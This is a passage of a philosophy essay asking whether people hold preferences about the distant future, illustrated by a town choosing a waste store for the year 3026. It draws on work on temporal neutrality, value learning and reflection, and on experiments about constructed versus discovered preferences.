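In the film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. His doctor assures him that this won't happen for billions of years. Scheffler thinks the scene is funny partly because we have a nagging sense that Alvy might be on to something. If humanity's end would make our activities pointless, it is puzzling that almost no one minds a distant end. In the Central Florida Public Media interview *A Philosopher's Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler said that Alvy might have a point if the universe were going to end in 10 or 20 years. Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 13*, says he is still writing his article even though the sun will run out of fuel in a few billion years.

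The effect therefore disappears somewhere between twenty years and several billion. Both of Scheffler's cases put the end within about a lifetime, so they don't show whether it disappears before or after the year 3026. The scores above illustrate how much this matters. If a generation is thirty years and people put 90 per cent of the weight on their successors, they score 34 with a century of successors and 97 with a thousand years, and further time can add at most 3 points. They have a large stake in whether humanity gets through the next thousand years. If people instead divide the weight equally between themselves and their successors, a century gives a score of 94, and the following nine hundred years add only 6. Both groups would be dismayed by the infertile world and neither would mind the end of the universe, so we can't tell from Scheffler's cases which group we resemble.

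Scheffler explains our calm by saying that we don't really know how to think about such vast spans, partly because we so rarely need to. A thousand years is much closer to a scale people use, though defenders of the practice view could apply the same explanation to it. People belong to churches and nations that count their past in centuries, and Scheffler describes traditions as practices that people maintain to preserve what they value beyond any one generation. He also holds that to value something is normally to want it to last. People seldom attach an end date to that wish. For example, a grandmother who wants her language to survive doesn't want it to last only until 2400.

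By 3026, though, the language and much else that she cares about may have changed beyond recognition. Hanson observes that our ancestors would have found many of our ways horrifying, and that people disagree about how different their descendants could become before they would rather have none. Scheffler believes that most of us want humanity to survive even though its values will change in ways we can't foresee and wouldn't always welcome. If he is right, attachment does extend to the people of 3026, but it still may not protect them from the waste, because a leaking store would make people ill without ending humanity. Scheffler hopes that we will want later generations to flourish as well as exist, but his two cases test only what we think about their existence.

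In another example, which he also describes on Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson compares two civilisations that each contain ten billion people in total. One has a billion people in each of ten generations, and the other has a million in each of ten thousand. At thirty years to a generation, the first lasts 300 years and the second 300,000. Hanson says that people clearly prefer the long-lived one, which strikes them as nobler and grander.

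That preference would be surprising. Someone who added up lives, weighting them equally, would be indifferent between the two. Someone who discounted later lives by even 0.1 per cent a year would strongly favour the short civilisation. At that rate, its people would count for as much as 8.8 billion people in the first generation, and those of the long one for only 34 million. Someone who prefers the long civilisation must value duration itself, or something that comes with it. They must also think that 300 years is not enough, which goes further than Scheffler's cases do.

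Callard's less flattering explanation is that people imagine themselves living in each civilisation, and in the long one they are probably far from the end. One test would be to ask them to imagine being in the last generation of either. If they still chose the long civilisation, a wish to be far from the end couldn't explain their choice. Hanson is unsure whether he ever ran the comparison as a survey or only wrote about it on his blog. He also describes it as two questions, which civilisation people respect more and which they would rather live in, and people can respect a civilisation without wanting to live in it.

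### Principles without a date

If someone leaves broken glass in a wood, a child may cut her foot on it next week or in a hundred years. Derek Parfit used a case like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to argue that the delay makes no moral difference in itself. Henry Sidgwick had held in the nineteenth century that, from an impartial point of view, when people live can't affect the value of their happiness. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments was indefensible and came from a weak imagination. Philosophers call this position temporal neutrality. It rules out pure time preference, which means valuing a benefit less only because it comes later, but it allows discounting for uncertainty.

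A resident who accepts temporal neutrality and thinks it bad to poison strangers can quickly form a view about poisoning people in 3026. She can also use the principle to work out how much to pay to prevent it. If she would give 30 dollars a year to protect strangers downstream from a leak next year, she should give the same to protect as many strangers from an equally certain and equally serious leak in 3026. She may have learned to care about strangers from short-term experience, but she doesn't need experience with thousand-year choices to reach this conclusion.

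The case that people already care about the distant future depends on more than neutrality about dates. A man who cares only about himself can agree that a toothache at 80 is as bad as one at 30, and still take no interest in a time when he will be dead. A woman who puts her neighbours first may refuse to pay for people in 3026 because they are strangers, and she would treat strangers alive today no better. Neither is discounting for time. Temporal neutrality extends people's existing concern for strangers to strangers of any date, and some people have little of that concern.

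People also fail to notice what their principles imply. Anyone who knows the rules of chess has accepted everything that follows from them, including which move is best, but few players can find that move. We could say that a resident who accepts temporal neutrality has a preference about 3026 in a similar sense, before she has thought about it. But once she sees the implication, she may decide that she never meant the principle to go so far, as Arrow did with strict impartiality when he saw how much saving it would require.

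Even if she accepts the implication, she may not care very much. Scheffler distinguishes valuing something from believing that it is valuable. To value it, a person must also be emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it and disposed to treat it as a reason for acting. Ruth, who judges the clean valley worth the money but votes for the cheap store, has only the belief. Even if her judgement amounts to a preference, it hardly motivates her, and supporters of the direct-concern view can't cite her acceptance of a principle as evidence that it motivates her more.

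### Wanting what we cannot picture

Ramsey's remark about imagination suggests an objection to both arguments. One might think that a person must be able to imagine something to want it, and nobody can imagine the year 3026. A resident who says she wants the valley to be clean in 3026 may just be picturing the valley as it is now.

People find even the fairly near future hard to picture, and many rarely think far ahead, but how often they think about a time is a poor measure of how much they care about it. *Cognitive representations of the future* (Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad, 2006) reports a web survey of 572 people in 24 countries. When they heard the word "future", respondents thought on average of a time 15 years ahead, with a median of 10, and their ability to imagine the future went "dark" at around 15 to 20 years. The Institute for the Future's *Survey Finds Majority of Americans Don’t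 Think about the Future* (2017), which polled more than 2,800 adults, found that over half of Americans rarely or never think about the far future, meaning thirty years ahead, and that 27 per cent rarely or never think about their own lives five years ahead. Most of that 27 per cent presumably still want to be healthy in five years.

In *Thinking About the Future*, Tonn and Conrad (2007) asked 572 people about ten periods, from the coming year to more than a thousand years ahead. Respondents could imagine the future clearly only for the next two to five years, but they wanted humanity to plan actively for most periods out to more than a century. On a scale from 1 (very) to 4 (not at all), their average answer was 2.82 for how clearly they could imagine these periods and 1.75 for how actively humanity should plan for them. If people needed a clear picture to have a preference, the two averages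 should have been much closer. However, the sample began with the researchers' own email contacts and was unusually well educated, and respondents gave up nothing by supporting planning. Their answers might express general approval of planning more than any wish about a particular century.

Descartes pointed out that we can't picture a thousand-sided figure clearly enough to tell it from one with many more sides, but we can still work out that its interior angles add up to 179,640 degrees. In the same way, we can reason about a thousand years as about 33 generations, and about a billion people as a thousand cities of a million people each. Someone who can't picture a thousand people or a million can still prefer that a thousand fall ill rather than a million, and can know why. The imagination objection therefore fails to show that people can't have such preferences, although it may explain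 why these preferences motivate them so little.

In the lectures that became *Life After Faith*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher described this weakening in himself. He said that it grows harder to take an intimate interest in people we will never know, and that his regret at missing the future declines into indifference as he looks further ahead. On the pleasure-based theory of desire, a concern that has faded this much is nearly gone. But regret at missing the future is partly a feeling about oneself, so a man can stop minding that he won't see the year 3026 and still judge that its people shouldn't have to drink poisoned water.

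He can't work out by arithmetic what else they will want, because he doesn't know what their lives will be like. He may not need to know that for the waste store, because it is enough that they will drink water.

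## The case that far-future preferences are unfinished and settled by reflection

On the reflection view, many people have not yet settled what they want for the year 3026, but they do know how they would want to decide. They are like a juror at the start of a trial, who doesn't know how she will vote but wants to hear both sides and would object to tossing a coin. A resident may be unable to say what a clean valley in 3026 is worth to her, yet have firm opinions about how to find out. She might want to learn what the waste does to people, argue with neighbours who disagree, and avoid deciding on the day her tax bill arrives. If she did this well, the preference she ended up with would be the one that counts as hers.

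Supporters of this view can accept much of the practice argument. Nobody has practised choosing for a thousand years ahead, but people practise making up their minds all the time. Ruth, for example, has let neighbours change her mind, sometimes regretted it, and learned which of them to listen to. The writers who worked out the idea in most detail were asking what a machine should learn from people, but we can assess their claims about human preferences separately from that question.

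### Familiar wants and distant ones

Paul Christiano, in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* (2015), describes two extremes of what one might learn about a person. One is her aims in familiar matters, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug in a program without adding new ones. The other is her preferences about very long-term outcomes, in enough detail that someone could keep pursuing her goals after her death or, if humanity disappeared, rebuild the kind of civilisation she would want.

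Christiano thinks people's preferences about the distant future are much harder to learn than their familiar ones. People are typically very uncertain about them and often give inconsistent answers even to simple questions, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's. They would also have to take a position on unfamiliar matters, such as which kinds of creatures to care about. In many of these cases, he doubts that there is any unified thing a person wants. A defender of the practice view could agree with all of this, but Christiano adds that we may know enough about someone's familiar preferences to help them think well about the distant ones.

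Suppose Ruth is comparing the two stores one evening. She misreads 30 dollars a year as 30 dollars a month, forgets what an argument was supposed to show, and is about to agree with her brother-in-law because she wants to go to bed. A friend could point out each of these errors without knowing what Ruth thinks about later generations, because each one gets in the way of something she is trying to do that evening. Christiano presumes that the usual errors of deliberation are like this. He suggests combining such corrections with other help, such as plenty of time and a large community of advisers. We could then say that an outcome is valuable to the extent that Ruth would judge it valuable after extensive deliberation.

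Even with every figure right, she may not know whether her rule against poisoning people should cover only those whose lives overlap with hers. Neither answer interferes with anything she is trying to do that evening, so her friend has nothing to correct. Her experience of making decisions is also a weaker guide here than elsewhere. She knows sleeping on a decision helps because she has lived with the cars and houses she chose that way, but she won't see the valley in 3026, so she can check her conclusion about it only by reflecting further.

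### What Fred wants

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with an easier case, in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. A resident is like Fred if she votes for the cheap store only because she wrongly believes that the waste will be harmless after 500 years. We only need to correct that one belief to know what she wants.

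In another of Yudkowsky's cases, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he believes hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition, which depends on the person Fred wishes to be as well as on the facts.

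He applies the same idea to humanity as a whole. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further in one another's company, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, so this differs from a simple majority vote.

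Working out such a volition may not give a clear result. Yudkowsky calls unpredictability or randomness in the outcome "spread". He uses "muddle" for contradictions among a person's wishes, as when a man won't want a banana if he gets one but will complain if he doesn't. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Fred would readily agree with his extrapolated wish if the distance were short, but would find it incomprehensible if the distance were long. Yudkowsky calls these measures ad hoc and expects to replace them.

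Yudkowsky thinks the distance of a volition affects what we should do about it. Suppose our remote future selves would very probably attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow. He thinks this may give us little reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably gives us a good reason to stop people destroying what we have. He would also leave options open wherever the future depends on decisions people haven't made yet. The philosopher Will MacAskill gave similar advice in a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin. He argued that we know too little about the best possible future to aim directly for it, and that locking in today's best guesses could preserve mistakes we can't yet see. For the waste store, this advice favours the durable design, because a poisoned valley would leave later people with fewer choices, but it also counts against a store that nobody could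 reopen.

Yudkowsky warns against overruling people on the grounds that they would choose differently after reflection. He says that people helping a friend shouldn't guess at the friend's deeper wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow someone's volition while that person protests. If residents voted for the cheap store, the council could give them better information and more time, but it couldn't overrule the vote by claiming to know in advance what they would conclude.

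### Two cases from Armstrong

The man in Stuart Armstrong's *Humans are not agents* doesn't want to live past a hundred but always wants one more year. Better information may do little for him. He may already know exactly how healthy he will be at 101, and he can correctly predict that he will want to reach 102, but he has no settled preference about which of his two wishes should take priority. Armstrong observes that the way somebody frames the question can influence such preferences, which is why either of the two philosophers can settle the matter for him.

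A town can be in the same position. Its residents may want to seal the waste store for good within a century, but every year they may also want to keep it open one more year in case someone finds a better treatment. Learning more about the waste won't settle which wish should prevail.

Supporters of the reflection view might suggest letting the man hear both philosophers before he decides. Armstrong rules this out by supposing that the first one persuades him permanently, but few people hold a new view that firmly, and the two philosophers could debate in front of him. Reflection would then settle his preference if he reached the same conclusion however they ran the debate. If he always sided with the last speaker, whoever set the speaking order would still be choosing for him.

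Armstrong also considers a well-off woman who says that if she were poor, she would put saving ahead of spending. If she really became poor, she would put spending first. He contrasts her with a man who says that if he were poor, he would ask his personal accountant for advice. We can disregard the man's remark because it rests on a mistake about what being poor is like. The woman's remark is harder to dismiss because, although it is wrong as a prediction, it also expresses what she now thinks a poor person should do.

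We can therefore separate what Ruth now wants for the valley in 3026, what she predicts she would want if she lived there, and what she would actually want. She now wants the river to be clean, and she predicts that if she lived there she would care about the river more than anything. But suppose by 3026 everybody in the valley drinks rainwater and the durable store occupies the only flat land. What Ruth would actually want, if she lived there, is the land.

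Her prediction is a factual claim, and she can drop it once she learns about the rainwater. But what she wants now would still conflict with what she would want if she lived in the valley, and neither preference need involve a mistake. The Ruth who lives in the valley would know it at first hand, which is a reason to defer to her, but the real Ruth will never have her preference. That preference would also depend on how she came to be there, just as Armstrong notes that a person made poor by medical bills may want different things from one made poor by a dubious investment. A Ruth who grew up after a leak in 2700 might be preoccupied with water. And because the town's choice of store affects whether there is a leak, residents who tried to consult the people of 3026 would be consulting preferences that their own decision had helped to shape.

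Relying only on what Ruth wants now also has a drawback, because people in the later situation may resent having to live by her earlier ideas about it. Armstrong suggests that if someone's preferences about a situation remain ambiguous, that may be a reason to avoid it altogether. He means morally ambiguous situations, not every distant or strange one. For instance, the town might avoid creating a valley where people have grown used to poisoned water, even if it hasn't decided whether their acceptance would make it all right.

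### Finding an answer or making one

The juror has something to get right, because the defendant either committed the crime or didn't, but it is less clear that Ruth does. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an ideal version of her would value. On that view, we can't define good reflection as reflection that leads to the truth about her values, because the result of the reflection determines that truth. We need some other way to distinguish good reflection from bad.

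He asks us to imagine a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. A woman who considers herself an altruist learns that it would convert her too. She may call this brainwashing now, but if she reads the novel, she will say it showed her a better way to live. She can foresee exactly how it would change her and still not know whether reading it is part of reflecting well.

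The order in which people meet ideas may also affect which view they settle on. Suppose Ruth goes to two talks. One speaker argues that it is wrong to poison people no matter when they live, and the other that we owe protection only to people whose lives overlap with ours. Ruth adopts any principle that sounds right to her and doesn't conflict with one she has already adopted. If she hears the first speaker first, she later rejects the restriction to overlapping lives as arbitrary. If she hears the second speaker first, she accepts the restriction and later rejects the wider principle as too sweeping. In either case, she hears both talks in full, makes no factual mistake, and ends up with a view she will continue to hold.

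The order in which people consider evidence about facts doesn't have to affect their conclusions. Suppose Ruth puts the odds of an early leak at 1 to 4. One survey should triple those odds and an independent one should double them, so she should end up at 6 to 4 whichever she reads first. If the order changed her answer, she would know she had made a mistake. It is hard to name a similar rule for weighing one principle against another.

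One could reply that Ruth's method is crude, since she should be willing to reconsider on Tuesday what she accepted on Monday. She could keep adjusting her general principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. This would remove some effects of order. But as Carlsmith points out, she would still have to decide how much weight to give to a simple principle and how much to her intuitions, and different weights could lead her to different equilibria. Yudkowsky also allows for more than one equilibrium in *What I Think, If Not Why*, where he refers to humanity's "possible reflective equilibria" and looks for whatever has the most coherent support among them.

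Carlsmith considers several ways to pick out the right method. We could require that Ruth have full information, but if facts alone can't tell her what to want for its own sake, they won't resolve a conflict between her ultimate aims. We could use whatever method she now favours, but she may be torn between methods, and she may want to be able to discover that her favourite was a mistake. Or we could use the method she would favour after ideal reflection, but that answer is circular, and far too many methods would pass the test. Even brainwashing Ruth into caring only about paperclips might pass, because she might well conclude afterwards that it had improved her judgment.

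She could try to check each method with a better one. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years, and can't see why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, identifies a similar difficulty: judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard. More powerful reflection may also produce stranger results. Carlsmith pictures himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, recommending that the world be filled with tiny mirrored machines for reasons his present self can't understand. His present self would be inclined to choose a world of happy puppies instead, and he doesn't know whether that would be a mistake.

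Defenders of reflection can hope that the different methods converge, so that thoughtful people who avoid obvious missteps end up in much the same place whatever they read first. Carlsmith accepts that this is possible. He adds that complete agreement may not be necessary. Probably few of his possible ideal selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, and this could be enough to make brick-eating a mistake for him. Likewise, most of Ruth's possible ideal selves might object to poisoning the valley, even if they disagreed about nearly everything else.

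Ruth has nothing to lose by trusting reflection if she has no strong convictions about the matter. If the methods converge, she gets the answer, and if they don't, no result is better than any other. But if she is already sure that it would be wrong to poison the valley, she might lose that conviction by following a method with no special authority.

Carlsmith ends up treating ideal selves as advisers whom a person may follow or ignore. On his account, she partly creates her values by choosing, and she has to keep choosing while she gathers information as well as afterward. Yudkowsky similarly doubts that any grand unifying theory of what to care about is waiting for us, and concludes that we shall have to find the answer "by making the decision". Psychologists have run experiments on preferences that people construct when asked, but Carlsmith's difficulty would remain for a person who could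 take as long as she liked.

### What a single answer would require

Reflection can find one answer that Ruth's values already imply only if those values are enough to favour one store over the other. Every way of reflecting that she has good reason to accept must lead her to the same store, whichever talk she hears first, and further thought must not change the result. She also needs grounds for excluding methods such as brainwashing, and those grounds can't depend on already knowing which answer is right. For the town to have a single answer, the residents must also reach the same conclusion or agree on a way to combine their conclusions.

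These conditions would be very hard to meet for the question of what the whole world should be like in 3026, but much easier to meet for a vote between two stores. Suppose Ruth could come to value a clean valley at anywhere from 40 to 400 dollars a year, depending on how she reflected. Reflection would not give a single figure, but she would vote for the durable store in every case, because it costs only 30. If the range ran from 5 to 400 dollars, some good ways of reflecting would lead her to the cheap store and others to the durable one. She could still think carefully, choose one, and hold to it for the rest of her life, but she would be deciding a question that reflection had left open.

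## Whether practice creates preferences or uncovers them

Even if careful thought leaves Ruth willing to pay anywhere from 5 to 400 dollars a year for the durable store, she will still give a single figure when a survey asks for one. Psychologists and economists disagree about what that figure represents. On the constructed-preference account, Ruth forms her preference while she answers. On the discovered-preference account, she already has a preference, but her first answers report it inaccurately, and practice with feedback reveals it.

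Whether practice creates preferences or uncovers them matters for the first premise of the practice argument, that preferences form through cycles of action and adjustment. If practice only uncovers preferences, they exist beforehand, and Ruth could have an undiscovered one about the year 3026. If people construct preferences, practice may still be what settles those preferences, but people can also give definite-looking answers without any practice. Researchers have tested the two accounts mainly on bets, household goods and unpleasant noises, because they can offer these to the same person repeatedly.

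### Two bets in Las Vegas

In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic describes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. Each person chose between two bets. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose each about equally often. But when the researchers later asked people for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot.

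Psychologists call this a preference reversal, and it can be expensive. Suppose a woman prefers the safer bet but values it at 8 chips and the long shot at 14. An experimenter sells her the long shot for 14, lets her exchange it for the safer bet, and buys that back for 8. She has lost 6 chips without playing either bet, much as the stamp collector lost 30 cents.

The stamp collector's preferences ran in a circle, but most of the gamblers' probably didn't. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman checked this in 1990 by also offering people a sum of money between their two prices. If the woman chooses 11 chips over the long shot, her price of 14 was too high. Only 10 per cent of the reversals involved circular preferences. The rest arose because people ranked the options differently when pricing than when choosing, and nearly two thirds of all reversals came from overpricing the long shot.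 People setting a price seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward too little, while people choosing focus more on the odds. When the prizes were cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of money, reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent.

The same thing happens with delayed payments. When people were offered a choice between 1,600 dollars in a year and a half and 2,500 dollars in five years, 74 per cent chose the earlier payment. When they were asked what immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each, 75 per cent put a higher value on the later one. In the usual model of discounting, choosing the earlier payment implies a discount rate above 13.6 per cent a year, while valuing the later one more implies a rate below that. More than half the participants did both, so an economist trying to measure how much they cared about later years would get a different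 answer from each question.

In "The Construction of Preference", Slovic concludes that people facing important, complex or unfamiliar decisions construct their preferences as they decide, rather than reading them off a master list. He draws on work by John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, who describe an "adaptive decision maker" with many ways of reaching a decision. She may start with a number and adjust it, go by the feature that matters most, or ignore differences that seem small. Her approach depends on how hard the task is, how much time she has and what form her answer must take. In a later book with the same title, however, Lichtenstein and Slovic ask whether we must *sometimes* construct what we want from whatever cues are available, which leaves room for preferences people already have.

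### What traders learn

In 1979 the economists Charles Plott and David Grether ran experiments designed to discredit psychologists' work on preference reversals as applied to economics. They listed thirteen possible objections to that work, but the reversals persisted. Other economists later eliminated them in markets where people repeated their decisions, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent.

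Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, from *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), holds that people may choose badly in an unfamiliar setting, but that their choices move closer to their underlying preferences as they repeat them and see the results. In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott had already conceded that direct tests can reject the theory of rational behaviour, but defended it by arguing that no alternative accomplishes as much. His hypothesis makes those failures less damaging to the theory, because they may reflect inexperience. However, the markets that eliminated reversals penalised inconsistency severely. People could have learned to give consistent answers to avoid the penalty, whether or not those answers expressed what they had wanted all along.

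John List looked for the same kind of learning among people who trade for pleasure or a living. In an experiment published in 2003, he gave visitors to a sports-card show one of two pieces of baseball memorabilia, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. About half should have received the one they liked less, and so should have swapped. Only 7 per cent of non-dealers who traded fewer than six times a month did, compared with 47 per cent of non-dealers who traded more often and 45 per cent of professional dealers. The infrequent traders' reluctance is a form of the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more highly because one has it.

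List ran a further experiment to check whether frequent traders had simply never had the endowment effect, and concluded that experience itself plays a part. This is good evidence that practice can remove an error, but it's less clear that practice uncovers a preference. *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"* separates uncertainty about what to choose from uncertainty about trading, and conjectures that the latter does more to discourage swapping. If so, List's traders had learned to be comfortable trading, and may have learned nothing about how much they liked either souvenir, since a dealer who plans to resell an item has little need to like it.

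Trading experience also leaves some inconsistencies in place. In an earlier study, List found that even professional card dealers could value a set of cards less than a smaller set contained in it. Ownership can also affect how much people value things when no trade is involved. Białek, Gao and colleagues, in *Owning leads to valuing*, combined 26 samples with 3,024 participants and found that people valued what they owned more than what they didn't, by a little over half a standard deviation. This "mere ownership" effect differs from the endowment effect, so it doesn't contradict List's findings on the endowment effect, but it suggests that chance differences in who gets what can influence people's valuations.

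### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

One way to test whether practice creates preferences or uncovers them is to give people different arbitrary starting points and see whether their preferences converge with experience. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, began with 55 business students at MIT and six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. For each product, the students wrote down whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. They knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase, so they had a reason to be careful.

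How much the students would pay for a cordless keyboard or a cordless trackball depended partly on an irrelevant number, which psychologists call an anchor. The fifth of the students with the highest numbers offered an average of 56 dollars for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered 16. Yet more than 95 per cent of all the students valued the keyboard above the trackball.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that a buyer often has only a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a woman would pay between 5 and 30 dollars for an average bottle of wine and between 10 and 50 for a rare one. If she is asked whether she would pay 25 dollars for the average bottle, she could say yes or no. Once she says yes, she uses that answer as a precedent and prices both bottles to fit it, with the rare one worth more than 25 dollars. Someone who saw only her later answers would think she had known what wine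 was worth to her from the start.

Even a buyer with no preferences can behave as if he had them, as the economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1962. Suppose a man has 10 dollars and picks at random how many bars of chocolate to buy. At a dollar a bar, he buys anywhere from none to ten, or five on average. If the price rises to two dollars, he can buy at most five, and his average falls to two and a half. He buys less when the price goes up, as economists expect of people with settled preferences, but only because he can afford fewer bars.

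Students might partly remember the market prices of wine and keyboards, so Ariely and colleagues next used something nobody buys. They played 132 people a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds through headphones, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. In each of nine rounds, everyone then named the least they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, and they often heard it and were paid. On average, people first asked about 10 cents wanted 40 cents and those first asked about 50 cents wanted 60, a gap that didn't shrink as they gained experience with the sound.

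This is hard to explain on the discovery account. The researchers assigned the starting prices at random, so there is no reason to think one group disliked the noise more. If experience were uncovering how much people really minded it, the two groups should have moved toward the same price. Plott's supporters can reply that the whole session lasted 25 minutes, whereas many of List's traders had years of experience.

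Later research makes the effect of anchors look smaller. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of how anchors affect what people will pay or accept. The average correlation between the anchor and the answer was 0.27, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 for the six products in the MIT experiment. For explicitly random anchors it was 0.21, so the anchor accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Paying people according to their answers made no discernible difference. Results varied so widely between studies that the average is only a rough guide to any single case.

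An anchor usually shifts people's valuations without fully determining them. We can't conclude that the other 96 per cent of the variation came from settled preferences, since people may also have been responding to passing influences such as their mood or the wording. But the MIT students' agreement about the keyboard and the trackball suggests that they already had some preferences. People may not always have such preferences about experiences. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, recalls the boy who persuades his friends that whitewashing a fence is a treat, and argues that people may sometimes not know whether a familiar activity is pleasant.

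Many researchers take a position between the two accounts. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, compare two people shopping for a pushchair, a man expecting his first child and an experienced mother. He can't tell whether a heavy one will be reassuringly solid or a nuisance, so he works out a preference in the shop, while she has pushed a heavy one for two years and wants a light one. To study how people get from his position to hers, Hoeffler and Ariely gave 84 students different kinds of experience with unpleasant sounds that varied in loudness, length and the reward for enduring them. Some students only read descriptions, some also heard the sounds, and some chose between sounds before hearing the one they had picked. Preferences settled fastest in students who had to make difficult choices, such as whether to endure a louder noise for a bigger reward.

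This supports the idea that practice makes preferences stable, but it is consistent with either account. The mother may have discovered an existing liking for light pushchairs, or she may have acquired it by using a heavy one. Making a choice can itself change what a person wants. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper about how AI systems influence people's preferences, reviews research in which people, after choosing, valued the option they had chosen more and the one they had rejected less. This happened most often when their preferences had been weak or uncertain. A resident who votes for the durable store in 2026 might therefore grow more attached to it each year, and take this as a sign that she had always cared about 3026.

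### The price of clean air

For decades, economists have used surveys to value things that nobody buys, such as wetlands or clean air. In this method, called contingent valuation, they describe an imaginary market and ask people what they would pay in it. This is the closest this research comes to asking Ruth what a clean valley is worth, because respondents have never bought a wetland and can't learn from having paid too much for one.

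Slovic thinks we shouldn't expect people to have stable, well-formed preferences in this sort of task. In one experiment, he and his colleagues asked people about an improvement in air quality and an upgrade to a computer. In 41 per cent of cases, people chose the better air as more valuable but put a higher price on the upgrade. People can think of nobler reasons for choosing clean air, and they can imagine what a computer costs.

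A study of road safety suggests how a similar difference could affect the vote on the waste store. When people chose between two programmes, 67 per cent picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally good. Their answers imply that only 4 per cent of them would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. A council might get a large majority for the durable store if it asked residents to choose, but find hardly anyone willing to pay for it if it asked how much the extra safety was worth.

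Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade argued in 1999 that people who answer willingness-to-pay surveys are expressing an attitude rather than stating a price. Someone upset about dying birds names a sum that conveys how upset she is. Her concern is real and may be years old, but it has no dollar amount attached. This would explain why quantity sometimes has little effect on the answers. In a well-known survey, different groups said what they would pay to stop 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil, and the average answers were all between 78 and 88 dollars. Someone picturing a single oil-soaked bird would feel much the same in each case.

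Defenders of contingent valuation, such as the economists Richard Carson and Michael Hanemann, reply that many surveys find people will pay more for a larger quantity of a good, especially when the questions are clear and the payment seems realistic. They blame many of the failures on poor survey design. They add that economic theory doesn't imply people would pay a hundred times as much to save a hundred times as many birds, since people have limited budgets and may care less about each further bird. These are fair points, and it would be unreasonable to dismiss all such surveys because of the oil pond result. But offering more for a larger quantity doesn't prove that people had a price in mind. The MIT students would have passed a similar test of whether offers rise with quality, since they offered more for the better wine, yet their offers still depended on their social security numbers.

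The strongest effect Li and colleagues found, by far, was a correlation above 0.8 in a field study of what people would pay for an environmental good. They treat this result as an extreme outlier. Respondents may also have taken the suggested price as a hint about the project's cost, in which case it was reasonable for it to influence their answers.

Slovic and two colleagues proposed that survey designers accept that they are helping people build values, and do so openly. The designers would take respondents through each consideration separately, then help them combine the results. This process could give Ruth a figure she could explain and defend, but it couldn't show that she had held it before the survey.

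### When nobody can practise

Suppose the council randomly divides the residents into two groups. It asks one group whether they would pay 10 dollars a year for the durable store, and the other whether they would pay 200 dollars. Then it asks everyone the most they would pay. If residents construct their preferences, the second group should name higher figures on average. Each resident should also be consistent afterwards, offering more for a store that lasts 10,000 years than for one that lasts 5,000.

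Supporters of the discovery account expect beginners to report their preferences badly, and everybody is a beginner at choosing for the year 3026. So when answers about the far future change with the wording of the question, which surveys about future generations can test, that doesn't by itself show that people have no underlying preference.

The accounts differ more in what they predict will happen next. The council could give both groups whatever comes closest to practice, such as several months to think, accurate figures about waste, and a series of real decisions about repairs whose results arrive within a year or two. If there is a preference to uncover, the groups should gradually come to name similar figures, because groups chosen at random should want much the same on average, even though individual residents may want different things. If each resident has simply built on the first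 number she saw, the two groups' figures should stay apart, however confident everyone becomes.

If the groups did converge, however, the training might have given everyone the same new preference. The council could check by running two equally accurate courses, one with examples about floods and the other with examples about mines. If residents reached the same figure after either course, the teaching would be less likely to have produced it. The figure could still come from a habit that everyone in the town shares, such as paying about as much for any good cause as they give to the lifeboats.

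Another test would compare several ways of asking. A method with a known, consistent error can still measure a real preference, because researchers can correct for the error. Suppose Ruth really values the clean valley at 60 dollars a year, and people tend to name prices a third too low in surveys. She should then say 40 in a survey and vote for any store that costs her less than 60. Her underlying value and the known survey error would predict both answers, and could then help predict her response to a new kind of question. If researchers had to assume a different underlying value every time they changed the question, they would have no reason to believe in any of them.

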